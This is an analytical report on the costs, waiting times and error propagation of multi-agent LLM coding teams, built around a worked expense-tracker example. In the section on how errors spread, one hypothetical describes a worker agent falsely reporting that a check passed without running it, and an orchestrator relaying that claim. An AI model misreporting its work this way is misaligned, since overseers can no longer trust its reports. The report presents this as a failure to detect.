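T is the average number of turns and S is the share of tasks that succeed. The centralised teams took 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2, so the teams took 3.85 times as many turns, an overhead of 285%. Dividing the teams' success rate of 0.463 by 3.85 gives an efficiency of 0.120. A single agent's efficiency equals its success rate, 0.466.

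| Arrangement | Turns | Overhead in turns | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 0.234 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.132 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 0.074 |

The efficiency score penalises teams heavily for extra turns. A team that never failed would succeed 2.15 times as often as these single agents, so any team that took more than 2.15 times as many turns would score lower. The score also doesn't account for the value of a success. If a failed job wastes a day of a developer's time, nearly quadrupling the turns may be worthwhile. Some of the extra turns go into checking, and the centralised teams had the lowest trace-level error amplification of the four team arrangements.

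The 285% overhead is measured in turns, although the paper sometimes describes overhead as messages or tokens. It says at one point that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, but those are exactly the ratios of turns. Elsewhere it says that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. Yet it also reports that the centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as the single agents. Since the two had almost equal success rates, the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure.

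The step limits are also hard to reconcile with the stated equal budgets. Single agents had at most 10 steps, while three workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45 in total. "Matched budgets" therefore doesn't establish that every system used the same resources. The 285% figure is an average over all six benchmarks, so it isn't specific to coding.

### Results on the two coding benchmarks

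On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised teams' success rate was 3.1% below the single agents', and on Terminal-Bench it was 19.2% below. These are relative differences of about 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points. The detailed results show how few tasks they rest on:

| Benchmark | Solved by single agents | Solved by centralised teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 94 of 180 | 91 of 180 | −3 |
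| Terminal-Bench | 62 of 180 | 50 of 180 | −12 |

Each total covers nine models that attempted the same 20 tasks, so the 180 attempts are less informative than attempts at 180 different tasks would be. The text reports eight models for these benchmarks, but the published averages also include Gemini 3 Flash. Leaving it out hardly changes the gaps. For any one model and arrangement, the 95% interval is about 20 points either way.

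The SWE-bench result is therefore close to a tie. On Terminal-Bench, seven of the 12 lost tasks come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 45% to 10%. GPT-5 rose from 30% to 45%. This is some evidence against using a team for short command-line tasks, but not enough to predict how a particular model would do.

The tasks also gave teams little opportunity to do better. As Lyu and colleagues point out, a SWE-bench fix usually changes a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide. Kim and colleagues' single agents took about 7 turns on average, while Geng and Neubig's took 84.5 steps on Commit0-Lite. All the models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest in the main comparison. Their study therefore provides little evidence about teams of current models that build a whole program.

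### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that coordination always adds overhead, and a strong single agent leaves fewer failures to correct.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to predict each configuration's success rate from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the size of the team. The threshold depends on two of its terms. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. According to the fitted formula, more agents help when:

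0.040 − 0.236 × z > 0

This is true when z is below 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The 45% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The conversion to 45% also seems slightly off, because single agents averaged about 46% and the estimated threshold is above that average.

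The coding results only partly fit the rule. On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised team beat the single agent for all three models that scored below 45% alone, and did worse for all six that scored above it. On Terminal-Bench, the three models that scored 45% or more alone also did worse as a team. But of the six weaker models, two improved, two got worse and two stayed the same, so a low single-agent score doesn't mean that a team will help.

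Chance can produce a similar pattern. If a single agent happens to do well on its 20 tasks, it is more likely to score above 45%, and the team is more likely to look worse by comparison. Running the single agent twice, once to sort the models and once to compare them with teams, would remove this problem.

Other studies found that teams improved on single agents that scored well above the threshold. CAID improved on a single agent that scored 53% on Commit0-Lite, and Lyu and colleagues' teams improved on single agents that scored between 67% and 80%. These scores measure the share of tests passed rather than tasks solved, and the teams were free to spend several times as much as the single agents. The threshold is more plausible as a limit for teams on a tight budget than as a general limit.

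### Which findings survive the checks

Kim and colleagues tested their regression in two ways. One check accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark, which makes 260 configurations on six benchmarks weaker evidence than 260 independent results would be. The other applies a stricter standard because the regression tests 19 terms, and some would look significant by chance. A p-value below 0.05 counts as passing.

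| Term in the regression | p, allowing for shared benchmarks | p, allowing for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Single-agent score × team size | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Number of tools | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.205 | 0.026 |

Only the single-agent score passes both checks. Its coefficient is positive, which means roughly that configurations do better on tasks where a single agent also does well. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that teams help less when a single agent is already good, but that claim depends on the second row, which combines the score with team size and fails both checks. The penalty for tasks with many tools passes only one check, so it remains a reasonable guess.

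The regression also became less accurate when the study grew. It explained 37.3% of the variation in configurations held out from the fitting, or 41.3% with a different measure of model ability. Google's January summary gave 51.3% for the smaller version of the study.

Kim and colleagues report that the regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. However, when they tested it on a web-browsing benchmark with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for each model and was wrong each time. The study's measurements and hypotheses are still useful to builders, but the formula isn't reliable enough to be the basis for choosing an arrangement.

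### Turns and team size

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Turns would grow faster than the number of agents, so a fixed budget would leave less for each agent as the team grows. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning gets worse beyond three or four agents.

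The curve fits the averages closely, but those averages come from small teams in different arrangements. With three agents, the independent teams took 11.4 turns and the decentralised ones 26.1, which means much of the variation is unrelated to team size. The values for six and ten agents are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues explain the steep growth partly by messages between every pair of agents, which centralised teams don't have. In a separate web-browsing test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, which is also evidence against a general limit of three or four.

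*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a different pattern for teams that develop applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to around eight agents, then rose. Eight agents may still use more tokens in total than a smaller team. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 70,000 each, the total rises from 400,000 to 560,000. A low figure per agent may only mean that each agent has less to do. The useful figure for a budget is the total for a finished job that passes its checks.

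### CAID's costs in dollars and steps

CAID's costs are more relevant to substantial coding jobs. Geng and Neubig report the average cost per task, from which it is easy to calculate what each additional point cost:

| Benchmark and model | Alone | CAID | Cost ratio | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.9 | $8.1 | 4.3 | $1.03 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | $1.6 | $4.5 | 2.8 | $0.20 |
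| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | $2.5 | $7.3 | 2.9 | $1.33 |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.3 | $6.5 | 2.0 | $0.52 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | $1.1 | $2.6 | 2.4 | $0.06 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | $2.8 | $4.7 | 1.7 | $0.26 |

The cost ratio alone would be a poor basis for a decision. MiniMax 2.5 has a higher ratio on PaperBench than either of the other models, yet its gains cost by far the least per point, because it had so often produced nothing when working alone. GLM 4.7 had a similar ratio on Commit0-Lite but gained only 3.6 points.

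Geng and Neubig also counted steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that steps and cost can grow at quite different rates. On Commit0-Lite, steps rose by 271%, from 84.5 to 313.3, while cost rose by 326%. On PaperBench, steps rose by 152%, from 66.8 to 168.3, but cost rose by only 97%. The average cost of a step on PaperBench fell from 4.9 to 3.9 cents, perhaps because each worker had a shorter conversation to reread than the single agent did.

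CAID's worktrees require merging, but they didn't add steps compared with a shared workspace. Teams that shared one workspace under instructions took 335.9 steps on Commit0-Lite and 190.0 on PaperBench, 7% and 13% more than CAID, and scored lower. Isolation may have saved more repair work than it created.

### What to log

Agents' own estimates can't replace these measurements. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that leading models' predictions of their token use correlated with actual use at no more than 0.39 and were systematically too low. The survey also calls for a standard way to attribute costs to roles, stages and communication patterns.

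The harness is the best place to do this, because every model request passes through it. It should write one record per request. For a worker on the expense tracker that is repairing a failed merge, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "currency-07",
  "agent": "worker-2",
  "started_by": "orchestrator",
  "task": "report-currency",
  "stage": "retry-after-conflict",
  "model": "gpt-5.6-sol",
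  "new_input_tokens": 3200,
  "cached_input_tokens": 41000,
  "output_tokens": 900,
  "files_read": ["models.py@4", "report.py@2"],
  "cost_usd": 0.0472
}
```

The cost is (3,200 × $4 + 41,000 × $0.40 + 900 × $20) / 1,000,000. Storing the token counts as well as the cost lets readers recalculate the cost of old runs when prices change. If a worker starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, the log should count that text when the worker sends it in its own request, but should not count the orchestrator's earlier requests again. The number after each file name is its version, which distinguishes a necessary reread of a changed file from a repeated read of the same text.

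From these records and the final test results, a builder can calculate:

- **Overhead in turns, tokens and dollars,** as three separate figures, against single-agent runs on the same jobs.
- **The orchestrator's input per request.** If it keeps rising, shorter reports or an earlier summary may help. If most of it is new rather than cached, something is preventing the cache from working.
- **Repeated reading,** as the share of file reads in which an agent opened a version that a teammate had already opened. A high share suggests that briefs leave out too much or that related files belong with one worker.
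- **Retries,** as the share of cost spent after a failed merge or a rejected write. A high share points to a bad division of the work.
- **Cost per accepted job,** which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of results that passed the final check.

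## Estimating how long the user waits

Token counts are a poor measure of how long the user waits, because two workers running in parallel for ten minutes use twice as many tokens as one worker but still take only ten minutes. The wait can mean the time until the job is finished, or the time until the system answers a question or accepts a new instruction while workers are still running. A team of agents can be fast by one measure and slow by the other.

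### The critical path of the expense tracker

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The job takes at least as long as that chain, however many workers there are.

Suppose the work on the expense tracker takes 4 minutes for models.py, 10 for storage.py, 12 for report.py and 6 for cli.py. Planning takes 2 minutes, and so does each merge with its tests. A single agent skips the separate plan and tests once at the end, so it needs 4 + 10 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 34 minutes. A team with two workers needs 30:

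| Minutes | Orchestrator | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Plans | – | – |
| 2–6 | – | models.py | – |
| 6–8 | Merges models.py | – | – |
| 8–18 | – | storage.py | report.py |
| 18–20 | Merges storage.py | – | report.py |
| 20–22 | Merges report.py | – | – |
| 22–28 | – | cli.py | – |
| 28–30 | Merges cli.py | – | – |

The two workers overlap for only 10 minutes, which saves that much time. Planning and two extra merges on the critical path add 6 minutes, so the user waits 4 minutes less.

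For any dependency graph, the finishing time of a part v is:

Finish(v) = latest Finish(u) among the parts v depends on + work on v + merge

A part with no dependencies starts when planning ends. The rule gives 8 minutes for models.py, 20 for storage.py, 22 for report.py and 30 for cli.py. It assumes that a worker is always free and that no merge has to wait for another.

Small delays can cancel the gain. If every worker first spends 2 minutes reading the repository, the delay occurs three times on the critical path and the team needs 36 minutes, 2 more than the single agent. If the single agent's 34 minutes also left out 2 minutes of reading, both would take 36 minutes.

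Merges can also form a queue. In the table, the merge of storage.py just fits into the last 2 minutes of work on report.py. If storage.py took 12 minutes as well, both changes would arrive at minute 20, one would wait for the other to merge, and the job would take 32 minutes. On large jobs, the queue can determine how long the user waits. Thirty parts with 2-minute merges take at least an hour, even with thirty workers.

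A better way to save time is to shorten the chain. Suppose the orchestrator spends 2 extra minutes defining every interface, and four workers then start at once, as Muku's planner would allow. The orchestrator merges models.py at minute 8, storage.py at 14, report.py at 16 and cli.py at 18, and the job ends at minute 20. Even if the worker on cli.py had to redo all its work and merge again, the total would be 28 minutes. A mistake in the definition of the currency field would cause a longer delay because it would affect several files.

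### CAID and STORM against the clock

In practice, teams have often been slower than single agents. Geng and Neubig measured the average time per task for CAID, which merges each worker's commits separately:

| Benchmark and model | Alone | CAID | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 693 s | 1,583 s | 2.3 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 752 s | 1,909 s | 2.5 |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 871 s | 1,388 s | 1.6 |
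| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,804 s | 2,080 s | 1.2 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 2,525 s | 3,042 s | 1.2 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 1,178 s | 1,449 s | 1.2 |

Workers run at the same time, but their changes are merged one at a time, and merging has to wait for tests. Communication and repeated testing add more time.

The step counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 help show how much the parallel work achieved. A team's time relative to a single agent's is the ratio of their steps divided by the ratio of their pace, measured in steps per minute:

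| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steps, compared with one agent | Pace, compared with one agent | Time, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, four workers | 3.7 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| PaperBench, two workers | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |

On Commit0-Lite, an orchestrator and up to four workers completed steps only 1.6 times as fast as one agent. To finish the task as quickly as one agent, they would have needed to be 3.7 times as fast, which would have required them to spend almost no time waiting. Sequential merging probably explains part of the shortfall, and dependencies that left workers idle may explain another part. Steps also vary in length, from opening a file to running a whole test suite.

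The comparison is a little unfair to CAID because its results were better. Few users want a single agent to stop early if it produces a worse program. A fairer comparison would measure how long each setup takes to reach the same quality, which these averages can't show.

For STORM, the system that checks every write in a shared directory, Liu and colleagues report minutes per point of score instead of plain times. Multiplying by the score recovers the total time, but only with the right score. The main text says they divided by the average score per library, whereas the appendix says they divided by the share of all tests passed. The appendix must be right. With its definition, STORM's total cost comes to $291 and its total time to 12.9 hours, which match the $292 and roughly 13 hours reported elsewhere in the paper. The totals for all 16 libraries of Commit0-Lite are then:

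| Model | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 389 min | 514 min | 776 min |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 442 min | 935 min | 768 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 839 min | 834 min | 1,260 min |

With Sonnet 4.6, STORM took about 49 minutes on the average library and a single agent took 24, so the user waits about twice as long for STORM to finish a library. STORM took fewer minutes per point (16.8 against 18.8) because it passed more than twice as many tests, but that measure doesn't show how long the user waits.

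Liu and colleagues also say that STORM makes better use of time than worktrees because it resolves conflicts as they arise instead of in a time-consuming merge. The total times don't support this explanation for Sonnet or DeepSeek. With those models, STORM took about 50% longer than the worktree team, so its advantage comes entirely from its higher scores.

STORM's total time stayed near 13 hours when the worker limit rose from two to eight, although the cost more than doubled. The larger team therefore did much more work in the same time, and scored higher. One likely reason the time didn't fall is that STORM works in up to two rounds, each of which lasts until its slowest worker finishes. A worker can take up to 80 steps, however many teammates it has.

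### Where parallel work has saved time

The best-known claims of large time savings concern Agent Swarm, a feature that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026. One orchestrator could direct up to 100 workers. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how Moonshot trained the orchestrator by rewarding good results while leaving the workers' model unchanged:

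Reward = λ₁ × workers started + λ₂ × share of assignments finished + quality of the result

The first term counters "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything with one agent. The second counters the opposite behavior, starting many workers without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depended only on the result.

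Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps" in a run, instead of the total number of steps. It divides a run into stages, and each stage lasts as long as its slowest worker:

Critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose each minute of work on the expense tracker is one step, and the orchestrator takes one step to start each of the three stages. The total is (1 + 4) + (1 + 12) + (1 + 6) = 25 steps. Giving half of storage.py to another worker doesn't change the total, because report.py still takes 12 steps. Splitting report.py into two 6-step halves lowers the total only to 23, because storage.py takes 10 steps.

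The measure rewards balanced assignments but doesn't track elapsed time. A merge whose tests run for 2 minutes could count as one step. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training agent teams for online research, warns that its step-based speed-up ignores slow tools, communication overhead and competition for computing resources. Redundant workers can also inflate that speed-up, because it compares a team's parallel work with the same work done in sequence.

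*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured time and the number of workers running at once. It tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The baseline for time saved is the team's own work, so a team could score well and still take longer than a single agent would. CAID's 1.6-fold pace on Commit0-Lite shows how this can happen.

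Moonshot's headline result does use a single agent as the baseline. On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks agents to collect many facts from the web into a table, Agent Swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and its advantage grew as the target rose from 30% to 70%. CAID's figures lack this kind of comparison at equal quality. It is less clear what Moonshot measured, because the technical report calls the saving execution time, while the announcement on Kimi's website describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into a similar saving in time.

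The saving was also smaller on BrowseComp, another search benchmark, whose questions take several steps of research to answer. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* guide reports about 40% fewer critical steps, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The guide's accuracy figures are far below those in the technical report, so they probably come from a different setup.

These results are weak evidence about coding. Moonshot AI's benchmarks for Agent Swarm cover searching, downloading, reading and long-form writing, and none of the eight SwarmBench tasks involves writing a program. When workers collect 200 articles, their subtasks have almost no dependencies, and a late article doesn't break the others. Agent Swarm now runs on the newer Kimi K3 with up to 300 workers, and Moonshot AI lists programming among its uses. However, the company still quotes a speed-up of about 4.5 times, and the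 guide relates its measurements to search.

Parallel work can save time in coding too. In Lyu and colleagues' long runs, the team beat the single agent on delta in less than half the time, though it never caught up on solar. *ParallelPilot* also cites a study in which a coding tool with better dependency analysis ran 2.10 times as fast, but doesn't state the baseline. A builder should therefore expect much less than a 4.5-fold speedup and be prepared for a slowdown.

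### Sequence, parallel work or several orchestrators

A dependency graph can suggest in advance whether parallel work is worth trying. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, derive conditions under which each of three strategies has the lowest combination of cost and delay. The conditions depend on how deep the chain of dependencies is, how many parts can run at once, and how the agents' costs compare. In words, they come to this:

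| Strategy | Best when | Expense tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one part at a time | Parts depend strongly on each other, and later work needs earlier results | Fits models.py at the start and cli.py at the end |
| Parallel: independent parts at the same time | The graph is shallow and many parts can run at once | Fits storage.py and report.py |
| Hierarchical: a separate orchestrator for each cluster of parts | The graph splits into clusters whose dependencies are mostly internal | Would fit if the job also included a separate website |

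Their program, OrchestRAte, analyses the graph with ordinary software and chooses a strategy for each request. The analysis adds less than 1% to the time a request takes. Compared with always working in sequence, costs fell by 28% on compliance reviews, 33% on document processing and 42% on sorting incident reports, while quality fell by less than one percentage point.

None of these tasks involves coding, and the savings are in cost. On highly parallel tasks, however, a system that always worked in parallel was still the fastest, because it spent no time choosing. If a builder already knows that the parts are independent, it makes sense to start them all immediately.

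*The Orchestrator Bottleneck* also gives a rule of thumb that coordination cancels out the benefits of planning once it uses more than about 15% of all tokens. Applying this limit to coding would be risky without testing it there first. In Lyu and colleagues' NL2Repo runs, the orchestrator accounted for about a third of the team's cost, yet the team scored slightly higher than the single agent. Some of that third was for work other than coordination, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

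### Answering while workers run

The second kind of waiting depends mostly on the harness. A blocking orchestrator starts workers and does nothing until they finish. A non-blocking orchestrator gets control back as soon as the workers have started, and the harness alerts it whenever a worker finishes or the user writes.

Suppose the orchestrator starts the workers on storage.py and report.py at minute 8, and at minute 10 the user asks for currency symbols in the monthly report. If the orchestrator blocks until both workers return, it doesn't read the message until minute 20. By then the worker on report.py has finished without the symbols. Blocking also delays the job, because the orchestrator can't merge storage.py at minute 18. It has to do both merges after minute 20, so the job ends at minute 32 instead of 30.

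CAID's non-blocking orchestrator keeps exploring the repository until a worker submits a commit. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern in a project that turned a field of mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Without being told to, the orchestrator started three to five workers on separate sets of files, supervised other work in the meantime, and merged results as they came in.

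A non-blocking orchestrator needs rules for handling interruptions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) points out that most agent teams are built for one request followed by one response, whereas a company's alerts, requests and scheduled jobs arrive continuously and differ in urgency. In the expense tracker, the orchestrator can pass the request for currency symbols to the worker on report.py and postpone a request for a new chart. If the user asks for a different currency field, the orchestrator should stop both workers, because anything they write after that may rely on the old definition.

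A fast reply from the orchestrator also doesn't guarantee that the worker will change course quickly. The orchestrator may answer within seconds while the worker spends another five minutes on a test run before it reads the message. A useful log records when the orchestrator replied to each instruction, when the instruction reached the right worker, and when that worker first acted on it.

### When the agents wait for the user

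The user can also cause delays. Suppose the worker on report.py asks a question at minute 12 and can't continue without an answer. If the user notices at minute 22, the job finishes at minute 40, because report.py is on the critical path.

The ParallelPilot study interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, acting as the orchestrator themselves. Most had started doing this to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. Eight typically ran three sessions. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort, and one found that reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

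The 14 developers usually stepped in when a session had finished, needed clarification, had hit an error or was taking unexpectedly long. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but developers missed these signals most often. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, yet still overlooked agents that had stopped to ask something. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, since all the developers came from the researchers' own organisation.

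The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard, and tested it with 16 other developers. Each had up to 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with the tool, and the same for six similar tasks without it.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
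| Noticed when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed them. But the last two differences were too small to rule out chance. The dashboard showed developers when to step in but didn't make them feel more able to change what the agent did. The 63% also leaves out some of the waiting that matters in practice, because nobody had to review or merge the code.

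An orchestrator can avoid some of these delays by answering foreseeable questions in its briefs. For other questions, it can tell workers to choose the option that is easiest to reverse, continue, and list the choice in their report. A worker should stop and wait only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay, such as before deleting a user's saved expenses.

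## How errors spread and where checks stop them

When a worker guesses instead of asking, the user doesn't have to wait, but other agents may build on a wrong guess. In the expense tracker, every record stores its amount in whole cents, so 1250 means 12.50. Suppose the field is just named "amount", and neither a comment nor the orchestrator's plan gives the unit. This omission can damage the program in several ways.

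### Four routes from one missing word

A mistake in the plan reaches every worker. None of the four briefs mentions cents, so all four workers may assume amounts are in dollars. If they do, their code works together: the user types 12.50, the program saves 12.5 and the report prints 12.50. Only expenses saved before the change are displayed incorrectly, because an old record of 1250 cents now appears as 1,250.00.

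A worker's false report spreads when the orchestrator records it as fact and passes it on to other workers. Suppose the worker on storage.py reports that old amounts load correctly, although it never opened an old file. The orchestrator marks the question as settled and repeats the claim in its brief to the worker on cli.py, which has no reason to doubt it.

An error in a shared file misleads the workers that read it. If the worker on models.py wrongly adds the comment "amount in dollars", the workers on storage.py and report.py will probably follow it, even if they would have guessed right without it. Correcting the comment later doesn't fix the code they have already written.

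Code from different workers can also pass its own tests but fail when combined. The worker on storage.py stores amounts in cents, the worker on report.py assumes they are in dollars, and each invents test data that fits its own assumption. Git merges both changes, and the report then shows even new expenses at 100 times their value.

| Route | In the logs | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | No brief gives the unit, and no worker asks | New tests pass, but a test with an old file fails |
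| False report | No matching command comes before the claim | The claimed test fails when the harness runs it, or doesn't exist |
| Wrong shared file | Two workers open the same version of models.py, then make the same mistake | Several modules are wrong by the same factor |
| Parts that don't fit | Every worker's tests pass, and the first failure follows a merge | Separate tests pass, but a trial from input to report fails |

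All four routes can put the same 1,250.00 on the screen, so the cause can't be identified from the symptom alone. The logs may also contain no error messages. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that runs that go wrong often finish without a hard error signal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. It also cites a study of about 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan at all.

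An orchestrator's weaknesses become weaknesses of the whole system, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). If the orchestrator splits the job badly, picks the wrong worker or handles a complex case poorly, the fault affects everything the workers produce, because they generally don't see the full task and so can't tell what the plan left out.

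The Gradient Institute's report illustrates how an error spreads with an invented supply chain. An agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as 105K. The next agent orders materials for 105,000 units, another rearranges the factory schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Reid and colleagues say that agents typically accept such input without question, but they don't measure how often. Coding workers do sometimes notice errors, and in a solar run one repaired its teammates' faulty call. However, that fault made tests fail, which a misread number may not do.

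### The odds with and without checks

Small risks add up quickly. Suppose the plan and each of the expense tracker's four parts are independently right 95% of the time, and the program works only if all five are right. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

A check that finds and repairs 60% of the workers' faults would raise the chance that each part is right from 95% to 98%.

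| What gets checked | Calculation | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 × 0.95⁴ | 77% |
| The plan | 0.98 × 0.95⁴ | 80% |
| The four parts | 0.95 × 0.98⁴ | 88% |
| The plan and the four parts | 0.98 × 0.98⁴ | 90% |

In this calculation the plan is one of five items, and checking it helps about as much as checking any one part. But checking the parts alone can't raise the overall success rate above 95%, because the plan is still wrong in one run out of 20.

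Majority voting works best when workers make mistakes independently, which they don't when they share a flawed plan. Suppose three workers each decide whether amounts are in dollars or cents, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all their mistakes come from a brief that wrongly specifies dollars, the three are wrong together, so the vote is still wrong 5% of the time and their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right.

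The same problem affects the 60% repair rate. A reviewer that compares the code with a faulty brief may catch many of the workers' mistakes but none of the errors in the brief. Using the same model for every agent adds another shared source of error. Reid and colleagues warn that such agents can all fail on the same input, which makes a shared mistake look like a reliable consensus. A reviewer is more independent if it gets the user's original request and a real data file from the old version, and doesn't see the plan until it has formed its own view.

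### What 4.4 and 17.2 measure

The most quoted numbers on this subject come from Kim and colleagues, who report that centralised teams amplify errors 4.4 times and independent teams, which have no orchestrator, 17.2 times. In this study, a team could fail at most 1.87 times as often as a single agent, because single agents already failed 53.4% of their tasks by the study's summary figures. The 17.2 therefore cannot be a ratio of failure rates, though readers can easily take it for one.

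Both numbers are trace-level estimates. Kim and colleagues define this ratio as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in the record of a run. The task-level ratio is closer to what a user cares about:

Task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks the single agent fails

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios below are calculated from the success rates and relative differences they publish for each benchmark, so the last digit of some ratios is approximate.

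| Benchmark | Single agents failed | Centralised teams failed | Centralised ratio | Independent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.8% | 49.4% | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.6% | 72.2% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Workbench, office tasks | 37.1% | 37.9% | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 68.2% | 68.1% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Finance Agent | 65.1% | 36.9% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 43.2% | 71.8% | 1.66 | 1.92 |

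On five of the six benchmarks, independent teams failed 13 to 22% more tasks than centralised ones. On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, they failed fewer. The first five results support the idea that an orchestrator's checks help, but the benefit is far smaller than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 suggests. The two coding benchmarks had only 20 tasks each per model, so neither coding ratio is precise.

The two well-known figures may not cover coding. The table that contains them also lists overall success rates of 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for centralised teams, which match the averages over the four benchmarks in the study's first version. The averages over all six benchmarks would be 45.5% and 43.9%. So although the table's heading mentions six benchmarks, its figures were probably calculated before the two coding benchmarks were added. This may also apply to the 285% overhead in turns,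 which appears in the same table.

Amplification also did little to predict which configurations succeeded. Neither its own effect in the regression (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant. Its interaction with the single agent's score (p = 0.022) suggests that amplification may do more harm where a single agent does well, but this result isn't significant after correcting for testing 19 terms. The regression also uses one fixed amplification value for each arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between, say, independent and centralised teams.

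The study's counts of error types are more useful to a builder, though they too probably come mostly from work other than coding:

| Type of error | Single agents | Independent | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | – |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | – |
| Numbers that drift, including unit mistakes | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
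| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Orchestrators seem good at noticing omissions but less good at noticing wrong numbers. A mix-up between dollars and cents falls in the category of errors they reduced least. The last row also makes the figure of 17.2 harder to interpret, because independent teams had no coordination failures by this count but scored highest on a measure of the work such failures cause.

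### A count of failures in seven systems

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read records of runs from seven agent systems and built a set of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST, from what they saw. When the experts tested how consistently they applied these categories, their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled a much larger collection of records, with an agreement score of 0.77 against the experts. The latest version of the study covers 1,642 records.

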